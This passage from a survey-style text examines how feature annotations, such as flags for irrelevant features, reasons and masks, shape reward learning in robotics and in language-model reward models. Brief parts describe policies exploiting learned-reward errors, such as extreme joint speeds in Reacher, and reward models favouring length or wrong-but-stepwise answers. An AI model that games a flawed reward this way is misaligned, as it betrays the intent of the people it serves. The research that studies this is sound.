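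The results from state inputs are less impressive with four tasks. On Pull, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.860, below the auxiliary loss (0.913), plain multi-task training (0.907), and even plain training on Pull alone (0.867). Averaged over the four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.878 and plain multi-task training scored 0.864, so reasons made little overall difference in this setting.

Ablations, which remove parts of the method, show that its accuracy depends mainly on the consistency loss. Without that loss, average accuracy after the swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726 with two tasks and from 0.878 to 0.745 with four. Removing the ratio regulariser as well made little further difference, giving 0.727 and 0.730. With four tasks, the version without the consistency loss did worse than plain training that ignored the reasons. A learner has to make the stated reason explain the preference and also stop other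 features from explaining it.

The ratio regulariser can still affect the inequality version, ReCouPLe-IC. In the workshop paper's two-task image test, increasing the regulariser's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raised ReCouPLe-IC's accuracy on Push from 0.653 to 0.927 but lowered it on Pick from 0.560 to 0.433. ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy barely changed.

People won't explain every choice, so Hwang and colleagues also removed some of the reasons in the two-task state test. With reasons on only 25% of the pairs, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.783 on Pick, compared with 0.820 with reasons on all of them. With reasons on 50%, it scored 0.767, so the exact share seems to matter little within this range. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases, such as "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy on Pick to 0.867.

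ReCouPLe-EC also improved with more comparisons, from 0.820 to 0.913 on Pick when the number per task rose from 1,000 to 2,000. The other methods' accuracy stalled on Place, consistent with Hwang and colleagues' statement that these methods quickly reach a ceiling. On Pick, however, plain multi-task training improved from 0.600 to 0.693 and the auxiliary-loss method from 0.620 to 0.760. ReCouPLe-EC with 200 comparisons per task still beat plain training with 2,000 on Pick (0.733 versus 0.693).

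In another test, the distractor was the background colour, and the reasons varied from pair to pair. The robot had to push a puck to a goal, with or without a wall in the way. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, plain multi-task training scored 0.367 without the wall and 0.227 with it. ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.713 and 0.760, and ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.793 and 0.900, so the looser constraint of ReCouPLe-IC worked better when the reasons varied.

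### A new task, and policies trained on the reward

Reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly" can apply to several tasks, so a reward might use them in a task that was not in its training data. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They then tested the reward on picking and placing without a wall.

A program generated the reasons from the components of the true reward. Let Δⱼ be the preferred trajectory's weighted value on component j minus the other trajectory's. The program picks component j as the reason with probability proportional to exp(Δⱼ), so differences of 2, 1 and 0 on three components would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Unlike Basu and colleagues' formula, this one uses signed differences, so it favours components that support the choice, although it sometimes picks one that doesn't.

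On the new task, accuracy was 0.547 for plain training, 0.553 with the auxiliary loss, 0.627 for ReCouPLe-IC and 0.663 for ReCouPLe-EC. The test had only 100 pairs, so ReCouPLe-EC ranked about 12 more of them correctly than plain training did. Transfer improved, but accuracy on pushing past a wall fell from 0.893 to 0.843.

The workshop paper held out a different task, pushing without a wall, and used twice as many comparisons. Accuracy was 0.328 with plain training, 0.695 with the auxiliary loss and 0.789 with ReCouPLe-IC. In both studies, the better version of ReCouPLe scored about 0.1 higher than the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss's gain over plain training varied much more, from almost nothing to 0.37.

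Hwang and colleagues also trained policies by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded behaviour and no new trials. They used the learned reward to score the recordings, some of good behaviour and some of bad. In the scenes with swapped colours, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the other rewards, most clearly on Pick and Pull. The result on Pull is surprising because ReCouPLe had been no more accurate there than plain training. On the new pick-and-place task, Hwang and colleagues report that ReCouPLe's policies succeeded up to twice as often as those of the other methods.

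They also found a correlation of 0.924 between reward accuracy under distribution shift and policy success in the puck tasks, though it was based on only a few methods. Offline training is also a less demanding test than the one Tien and colleagues used. Their policy could take any action in the simulator, and it reached joint speeds that no recording contained. A policy trained only on recordings has less opportunity to exploit errors in the learned reward.

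All these tests ran in simulation, and no person supplied the reasons. In the cube tasks the reason was always correct, and in the puck tasks it came from the true reward. The results show what ReCouPLe can do with good reasons, but they don't show how well it works with the reasons people actually give.

ReCouPLe combines everything into a single reward, whereas *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasons separate. Annotators name qualities such as speed or carefulness in their own words and say which trajectory is better on each. One reward model then scores each quality separately, and the policy takes the desired scores as inputs.

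In one simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one, and the goal was to place it quickly on the right. Keeping the scores separate let the policy combine behaviours that never appeared together in the recordings. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method improved on sparse rewards and ordinary preferences by 38 percentage points. It also builds on a pretrained vision-language model, so a word such as "speed" may already be partly connected to what the camera shows. ReCouPLe has to learn that connection from the comparisons.

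### Penalising sensitivity to everything else

Masked IRL, which the discussion of swaps introduced, starts from the features that don't matter. (Its lead author is Minyoung Hwang, while Minjune Hwang leads the work on ReCouPLe.) It learns from demonstrations paired with instructions, and assumes that the probability of a demonstration rises exponentially with its total reward. One network handles many preferences by taking the instruction as an input. Training minimises

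L_demo + λ × L_mask,

where L_demo measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations. L_mask is the average over demonstrations of

Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|.

The first sum runs over the states in a demonstration and the second over the numbers that describe each state. A language model sets mⱼ to 1 if the jth number matters for the instruction and to 0 if it doesn't. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1.

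When the reward is a weighted sum, adding this noise to input j changes the reward by an average of |wⱼ| / 2. The mask therefore works like a penalty on the absolute values of the irrelevant weights. If it marked colour as irrelevant in the two-box example, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) would have penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for each state. All three fit the choices equally well, so any λ above zero would favour the reward based only on size. One task is enough here because the mask identifies the colour input directly.

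Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this on preferences about five features of a robot arm carrying a mug: its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. For each feature, the simulated person wanted more of it, wanted less of it or didn't care. Leaving out the case of not caring about any feature, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The researchers trained the model on 40 of these, then fine-tuned and tested it on 30 others, with objects in new positions.

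The masked learner ranked trajectories at least as well as one given the instruction but no mask. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

On the physical robot arm, adding noise to the irrelevant inputs changed the masked reward less than the other learned rewards. The penalty trains the model to ignore such noise, so the loss of true reward is a more informative measure. The remaining loss was about a third larger with the language model's masks than with perfect masks.

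A mask also can't remove a distractor that the learner can reconstruct from relevant numbers. "Stay away from the laptop" makes the positions of the arm and the laptop relevant and the person's position irrelevant. If the person always stood half a metre to the left of the laptop, the reward model could still learn to avoid that spot. The researchers varied the object layout, which makes such a fixed offset less likely.

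### What is lost when a model does the annotating?

In Masked IRL, the person gives the demonstration and the instruction, and GPT-4o generates a mask that marks what is irrelevant. This saves people from a task few could do well. Someone can ask a robot to keep a mug upright without knowing which of the nine numbers in a rotation matrix describes its tilt. When the instructions were clear, GPT-4o's masks left out nothing relevant.

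The model is less reliable at inferring what the person wants, because it has only what the sentence implies. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" may also expect the mug to stay upright but not think to mention it. A mask based on the sentence would mark the mug's angle as irrelevant, and the penalty would discourage the learned reward's dependence on it. The simulated instructions came from the true reward, so the simulation did not test such unspoken wishes.

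Some of the judgement also came from the researchers, who used the prompt to tell the language model to use horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person, and to explain which way the gripper's axes point. A new robot or task would need new instructions like these.

When an instruction is vague, such as "stay away", a second model, GPT-5, first fills in the missing word. Over five rounds with six preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The researchers trained the rewards on the suggestions from the most accurate round, so typical results would probably be somewhat worse. With these clarified instructions, Masked IRL ranked trajectories 21.4% more accurately than a learner that used the vague instructions and no masks.

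Inferring the missing word from the demonstration brings back some of the original ambiguity. An arm that swings away from the laptop may also swing away from someone behind it. In such cases GPT-5 is prompted to return both instructions, so the training data can include one that the person giving the instruction didn't mean. That person could resolve the ambiguity by saying "the laptop".

In Masked IRL, no one checks the mask, whereas the method in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* lets the user reject a proposed invariance. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest refining the masks with interactive human feedback.

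### Penalties and extra data

A statement that colour is irrelevant can become a penalty or a set of new examples. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, both push the weight on colour towards zero, but they require different kinds of access to the features and the scene.

| Use of the annotation | Access to features | Access to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Swap augmentation | A separate value for each feature | The learner must be able to build options with exchanged values |
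| Edited scenes or images | A concept that an editor can change | A simulator or image editor, and a label that stays correct after the edit |
| Masking penalty | A separate input for each feature | None, since only the reward model sees the altered numbers |
| Projection penalty | No list, but a representation that links words to the right property | None |

The masking penalty takes little computation even when many inputs are irrelevant. With 15 irrelevant numbers, it needs 15 altered copies of each state, while the full set of swaps would add up to 32,767 comparisons. The altered states also don't have to be physically possible, because no robot acts in them. But the penalty can't be applied this way to a camera image, where no single pixel stands for colour or size. Luo and colleagues showed that editing can still work on images. ReCouPLe also handles images if the training tasks vary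 enough to show what the reason refers to.

A wrong flag affects the approaches differently. If someone says that colour is irrelevant when it does matter, the swapped copies cancel whatever the model could have learned about colour from that comparison. With a masking penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the flag. How strong it must be depends on λ, which Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set to 10 in simulation and 1 on the physical robot. A higher λ removes distractors more thoroughly but also makes wrong flags harder to overcome.

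Penalties are also better suited to distractors that are part of the motion itself, such as joint speed in Reacher. Swapping speeds between two recordings would change the movement, whereas a masking penalty only requires altering the speed value and comparing the two rewards. The noise would need a much wider range than in Masked IRL, because a neural network that is insensitive to changes of up to 1 around ordinary speeds may still give a large bonus at the extreme speeds that optimisation finds.

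## What happens when people name the wrong features?

A wrong flag can leave a learner worse off than no annotation. Suppose a robot's owner picks boxes by size but tells the robot that size is irrelevant. For each comparison in which a large red box beats a small blue one, swap augmentation adds a copy in which a small red box beats a large blue one. By the symmetry argument for swaps, the weight on size falls to zero, leaving colour as the only feature that can explain the owner's choices.

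### Wrong flags and missing flags

The table shows how often the learned reward picks the large box when that box is blue and the small one is red. It assumes that every training comparison pairs a large box with a small one of the other colour, and that the owner picks the large one 88% of the time. The reward is a weighted sum, and the learner has plenty of comparisons.

| Training comparisons | No flag | Colour flagged (correct) | Size flagged (wrong) |
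|---|---|---|---|
| The large box is always red | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The large box is red in 80% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| The large box is red in 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a learner without flags picks at random, as in the original two-box example. With the wrong flag, it firmly prefers the small red box. In the second row, the learner would have found the right reward without any flags, because one comparison in five shows a large blue box.

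Failing to flag a distractor is a milder mistake. Without a flag on colour, the learner loses 38 percentage points in the first row and nothing in the other two, although with less data it would also learn more slowly. More varied comparisons make up for a missing flag, but not for a wrong one if each new comparison comes with the same flag and the same swap. A learner that treats the flag as final will also stop querying size, since none of its remaining hypotheses gives size any weight.

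Forgetting to name a feature can cause either mistake, depending on the question. If the learner asks which features are irrelevant, a person who forgets colour fails to flag it. If the learner asks which features were important and treats the rest as irrelevant, as Peng and colleagues do, a person who forgets size wrongly flags it as irrelevant. Participants in the pilot on unaided diagnosis made omissions of this kind.

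Occasionally flagging a causal feature by mistake reduces its learned weight without eliminating it. Suppose the boxes in each pair have the same colour, so only size varies, and the true weight on size is 2. If the owner wrongly flags size in 10% of the comparisons, the fitted weight drops to 1.46, and at 25% it drops to 0.99. The percentage drop in weight is larger than the error rate because each flagged comparison enters the data twice.

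### When should a flag count only as evidence?

A learner can obey a flag as a hard constraint or weigh it against the choices. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, G the gain from obeying a right flag and L the loss from obeying a wrong one, both measured against ignoring it. Obeying pays on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L).

In the first row of the table, G and L are both 0.38, so the learner should follow any flag that is more likely right than wrong. In the second row, G is 0 and L is 0.61, so following a flag can only do harm.

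Suppose people wrongly flag 21% of relevant features, the error rate in the user study in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, and correctly flag 90% of irrelevant ones. If half of all features are irrelevant, p is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.21), or 0.81, which is high enough for the first row but not the second.

A real learner seldom has information about which row describes its data, but it doesn't need that information if it treats the flag as evidence. With these rates, a flag on size multiplies the odds of the colour reward against the size reward by 0.90 / 0.21, or about 4.3. Each time the owner picks a large blue box over a small red one, that choice divides the odds by 7.4. One such choice outweighs the flag, and two outweigh it by about 13 to 1. If the data contain no such choices, the flag determines which reward the learner favours.

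A hard constraint is reasonable when a wrong flag is nearly impossible, as with a time stamp in the corner of a camera image. Otherwise the learner should use a soft constraint, so that evidence from people's choices can outweigh the flag.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. Random errors in feature answers did little lasting harm in Basu and colleagues' simulations. But someone who misunderstands what the feature "size" refers to will make the same error every time, so a hundred flags from that person deserve little more weight than one.

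### Can people tell what drove their choices?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can explain their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly have caused it, so they are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

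In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

People also named influences that had no detectable effect. In another study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, but some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. A learner that relied on such reports would treat an irrelevant feature as relevant.

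A third study is relevant to methods that ask for a preference on each feature. Students watched a teacher act either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these attributes attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group insisted that the attributes had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike of the teacher had lowered their ratings of the attributes. Someone who likes a robot's trajectory overall may likewise rate it higher on every feature, including features that didn't affect their choice.

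Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also noted that another factor may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling More Than We Can Know* therefore shows that people's reports can be badly wrong, but not how often they are wrong about ordinary choices.

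Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, the shoppers may have known how they compared the stockings. This defence is of limited help in reward learning, which requires identifying the features that influenced the choice.

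People will even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when later interviews were included. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike.

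After a swap, some people gave reasons that cited features only the rejected face had, while others still described the face they had originally picked. Independent raters found these reasons as detailed, emotional and certain as those given for real choices. A learner therefore can't assume that a confident or detailed answer is accurate. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea, where people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but they don't show that the reasons for real choices are usually wrong.

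A more direct test compares the weights people say they used with the weights that best fit their choices. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) points out that a mismatch can come from an error in either estimate, the one based on the person's description or the one based on their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies from the 1970s and 1980s got the choice-based estimate wrong by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In that paper's data, only 40% of people did so, and the others used shortcuts such as deciding by a single attribute.

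Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding people who had used a single attribute lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A panel of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

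Morris and colleagues also paid observers to infer each person's weights from that person's choices. The observers' average correlations were lower than those for people's own reports, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an outsider can't work out by watching, and feature queries are meant to collect this kind of information.

Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how introspective people considered themselves. A learner would have to test each annotator, for instance by comparing their stated reasons with their choices between options that differ in only one feature. The task also made accurate reports easier, because participants saw the attributes listed in a table and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose.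 This makes it more like Peng and colleagues' mushroom task than like judging a video of a moving robot.

Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, reported a more discouraging result. Of 471 people, only 12.9% gave a ranking whose top attributes matched those inferred from their choices. But each person made just 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, so the inferred rankings must have been noisy, and this noise probably explains some of the mismatch.

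### What mattered and what ought to matter

The shoppers who denied that position affected their choices were wrong, but "position doesn't matter" is still the right instruction to give a machine. A reward fitted to their choices would score the far-right pair about 1.4 higher than the far-left pair (the natural logarithm of four), and swap augmentation would remove that difference.

People can be asked what caused their choice ("Why did you choose this one?"), as in Basu and colleagues' feature query, or what should matter ("Should position count?"), as in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. The learner should treat these two kinds of answer differently when they conflict with the data. If someone reports that size played no part but picks the larger box 18 times out of 20, the report is probably mistaken, and the learner should trust the choices. If the same person says that size should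 play no part, the 18 choices may reflect the bias the person wants to remove. In that case, letting the choices overrule the person's answer would preserve the bias.

The odds calculation above therefore applies to reports about causes. A person's choices can reveal a conflict with their statement about what ought to matter, but can't resolve it, because the person may have misunderstood the question or may want to correct a habit. The learner could point out the conflict and ask whether the robot should follow the statement or the choices. An annotator hired to judge on someone else's behalf may not be entitled to decide that.

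### Marked words and minimal edits

Larger experiments on feature annotations come from text classification. They train classifiers rather than rewards, but they test what happens when the source of the text changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, without unnecessary changes. Words that the workers left alone then appeared under both labels. "Horror" and "romantic", for example, predicted the label in the original reviews but not in the original and rewritten reviews together.

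A linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews correctly classified 85.1% of other original reviews but only 54.3% of rewritten ones. When trained on an equally large mix of originals and rewrites, it correctly classified 83.7% of originals and 87.3% of rewrites. Training on the mix also improved accuracy on new kinds of text. For BERT, a pretrained language model, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. One of the five models did slightly worse on Amazon reviews after training on the mix.

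Rewriting can introduce the same kind of error as a wrong flag. If a worker overlooks a phrase that expresses an opinion, the phrase appears under both labels, and the classifier learns to discount it. Two workers who edited the same review often changed different words. The overlap between their edits averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. Some of this variation is harmless, since there are several ways to change a review's verdict, but one worker's edits are still an incomplete list of what matters. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger changes than these minimal edits, and in some settings its rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than the human ones did.

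Marking words takes less work than rewriting. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 film reviews in which people had marked the passages that revealed the verdict. It also used about 6,300 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One method trained a model to predict both the label and the marked words. The other trained a model to extract such words, then trained a classifier on only the extracted words.

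The table shows results for ELECTRA, another pretrained language model. It reports accuracy for sentiment and F1, a related score out of 100, for inference.

| Task and test data | No marked words | Predicts marked words too | Receives only extracted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, film reviews as in training | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
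| Sentiment, tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference, sentence pairs as in training | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference, a broader collection (MNLI) | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

For sentiment, using the marked words made little difference on familiar reviews but helped on product and restaurant reviews, a benefit that an ordinary held-out test would not have shown. For inference, using them lowered every score. The method that discards all unmarked words, which is close to a hard constraint, had the largest gains and the largest losses. The method that only adds a prediction task lets the classifier keep using unmarked words, and it gained less on the reviews and lost less on inference.

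Where annotations helped, a few were enough. ELECTRA scored 84.5% on Yelp when 25% of the reviews had marked words, and 84.6% when all of them did.

Katakkar and colleagues also tried an older linear method that treats marked words as evidence. It deletes some of the marked words from a review and trains the classifier to favour the review's label more strongly on the full text than on the shortened one. Training penalises failures to do this but doesn't rule them out, so the labels can outweigh a wrongly marked word. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon, though both starting accuracies were close to chance.

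The marks probably failed on inference because a word's relevance depends on the rest of the sentence pair. "Amazing" suggests praise in almost any review, but "dog" can support a conclusion in one pair and contradict it in another. People marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the inference data, so the inference marks did little to narrow down the vocabulary.

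The annotations may also have introduced a new spurious correlation. The marked words in a pair of sentences overlapped much more when one sentence followed from the other than when the two contradicted each other (0.30 compared with 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). The gap was smaller when all words were counted (0.25 compared with 0.16). A model that focused on marked words could therefore learn to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The failure may be specific to these methods, since Katakkar and colleagues note that Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) improved inference by using human explanations to guide a model's attention.

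### Features that matter only in some situations

A flag can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. If someone correctly says that a stove doesn't matter when it is cold, a learner that applies this everywhere will also ignore the stove when it is hot.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid this by learning how the situation changes each feature before they learn the reward. For each feature, a small neural network takes the ordinary value and the full state, and produces a calibrated value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated values. Suppose one path is near the stove and another is far from it, with ordinary values of 0.2 and 0.9. The network might map both values to 0.5 when the stove is off, and to 0.1 and 0.9 when it is hot. With a weight of 2, the two paths' rewards differ by zero when the stove is cold and by 1.6 when it is hot. Because the weight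 stays the same, a person's remark about a cold stove doesn't reduce the general importance of safety in the learned reward.

The networks learn from contextual queries, in which people compare how well two states respect one named feature. Training gives "equal" answers ten times the weight of other answers.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. After learning the calibrated features, the robot had to learn ten new rewards from ordinary preferences. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from preferences across many tasks. When the situation affected only one of three features, the method needed up to ten times fewer preferences than they did to reach the same accuracy.

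That test gave the method an advantage, because all 100 of its contextual queries concerned the affected feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues assume that users can identify that feature, but people could get this wrong. When all three features depended on the situation and the method had to divide 300 queries among them, it still did best, but by a smaller margin.

The learned features also largely missed a distinction that mattered. With a full cup, the calibrated distance from the laptop should have been low in most places and high at the edge of the workspace, but the network gave low values almost everywhere. The effect was much like that of someone wrongly flagging the feature in that situation. The researchers again blame random sampling and suggest choosing the queries more carefully.

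In the study with 12 people, participants answered 100 queries for each of two features, then rated the results without knowing how much data each had used. They rated every calibrated version above the uncalibrated feature, and the version trained on 50 answers above the one trained on 25, but the last 50 answers added little. Since only the participants knew what they wanted, their ratings show that the robot learned what they taught it, but can't be used to detect cases where someone taught the wrong thing.

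## Do feature annotations work for language-model reward models?

In the kitchen tasks, people could compare two states on one named feature because the robot's state contained a number for it. A reward model for text has no such number, since it is usually a language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single score. Length, flattery and formatting are properties of the whole answer, so a developer can't delete them from the input or exchange them between two answers, as swap augmentation exchanges the colours of boxes. Marking words helped some text classifiers but doesn't help here, because no particular word determines an answer's length. To change one of these properties, someone has to rewrite the answer, which often changes other properties too.

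### A longer answer that is also more accurate

Suppose the question is how many moons Mars has. One answer is "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, which both orbit close to the planet", and the other is "Mars has one moon". An annotator picks the first because it is right, but it is also longer. As with the boxes, more pairs like this would not show whether correctness or length should earn the reward.

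Three edited pairs would do this. The table gives the probability that each reward assigns to the first answer winning. It uses the same weights as the box example, with accuracy in place of size and length in place of colour.

| First answer against second answer | (2, 0): only accuracy counts | (1, 1): both count equally | (0, 2): only length counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair: long and right against short and wrong | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
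| Long and right against long and wrong | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Short and right against long and wrong | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Long and right against short and right | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

If length doesn't matter, the right answer should win in the second and third rows, and the last row should be a tie. Only the first reward fits all of these labels.

Writing the edited answers is harder than recolouring a box. "Mars has one moon. In other words, a single natural satellite orbits the planet" is longer without adding a fact, but readers may reasonably dislike the repetition. Shortening the correct answer to "Mars has two moons" removes the moons' names, which some readers want. Both edits change something besides length, so the label for the new pair may be wrong.

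Another approach is to build concept scores into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to score each answer on ten concepts, including correctness and verbosity. A second network sets each concept's weight based on the question. A developer could then set the weight on verbosity to zero, although the score for "helpfulness" might still rise with length.

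The training data include comparisons on individual features, such as which answer is more coherent. The learner chose these comparisons by information gain and learned the features faster than with randomly chosen ones, but its accuracy on overall preferences was about the same. GPT-4o made the comparisons in place of a human annotator. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, so the study doesn't show whether the reward would stay accurate under a distribution shift.

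### Finding out what annotators reward

People can only flag features they have noticed, so Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search preference data for candidate features automatically. They represent the content of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features, learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature from five examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in word count held constant.

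On LMArena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often complied. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Most of its annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they probably rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, not because they opposed it. A reward model trained on these choices could penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

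Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the features that predicted preferences. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful for understanding the data, but nobody asked them which features a reward should depend on. A language model also compared the features with the reasons annotators had written for 5,000 of their choices. The reason matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues caution that the features predict choices but may not cause them.

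They then judged one feature, the preference against refusals, to be unsafe. On the basis of that one judgement, they themselves reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the preference was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on the other questions did not change detectably. They did not train a policy on the new reward to see how it behaved under optimisation.

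The people who made the choices can also judge the features. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, with 20 choices each. A language model had identified ten features for each domain, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the system would infer from it. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The system used these answers as a starting estimate of how much weight the person gave each feature, which their choices could still override.

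The table shows how much accuracy on held-out choices changed when the learner was given the answers as well as the choices, with the same ten features in both cases.

| What participants could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change its strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The 0.7-point drop could be due to chance. Participants in that group still clearly preferred the profile based on their edits to the one based on their choices alone, even though it predicted their choices no better. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

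The answers helped most when the learner had seen few choices. All the test choices came from the same sessions as the training choices, so the study measured learning speed and accuracy without a distribution shift. Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted 15 features from chatbot responses, but did not test them with people. Those features captured only 6% of the variation between responses, while the features for dilemmas and films captured about 15%. Ordinary chatbot responses may differ in too many ways for a short list of features to cover.

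### Why an attribution is not enough

A developer could also start from a trained reward model, show annotators what contributed to a score, and ask whether it should have. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a problem with linear attribution, a common way to calculate these contributions. The score is a weighted sum of the values in the model's final internal state, and that state is the sum of what each component added, so the score divides exactly into one contribution per component.

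Nadaf measured each component's causal importance by replacing its activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer and recording the change in the model's score. If linear attribution identified the important components, it would rank them similarly, but the average rank correlation across 64 components was −0.256 in the Skywork reward model and −0.027 in the ArmoRM reward model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

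For one answer pair in Skywork, a component in the last layer contributed most to the score, but replacing a component in the first layer changed the score most. Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a late one, whereas all later components depend on the early ones. The correlations come from three answer pairs per model, so their exact values are unreliable.

These attributions concern parts of a network, whereas annotators would more likely see attributions to words or to features such as length. The result doesn't show that those are also wrong, but they too can differ from the effect of changing the word or feature. For example, "length contributed 2 points" doesn't mean that a shorter answer would score 2 points less. An annotator who flags length on that basis may correct a dependence that doesn't exist and leave the real one uncorrected. The film study suggests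 that people would not reliably notice the mistake. Showing annotators two versions of an answer with their scores would be safer, because they would then judge a dependence that has been tested.

### Adding and removing the suspected feature

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the scored answers. Their system compares two answers and proposes features that might explain the gap in their scores, such as "uses concise, direct wording". Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the answer's score and the second should lower it. He and colleagues train the system to favour explanations that pass both tests over ones that do not.

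In one example, the problem is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.81 to a step-by-step solution that ended in v = 24, and 2.39 to a bare answer of v = 4. Both are wrong, since v = −1. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the step-by-step solution lowered its score by 3.59. This is good evidence that showing steps raises the score, even when the steps are wrong.

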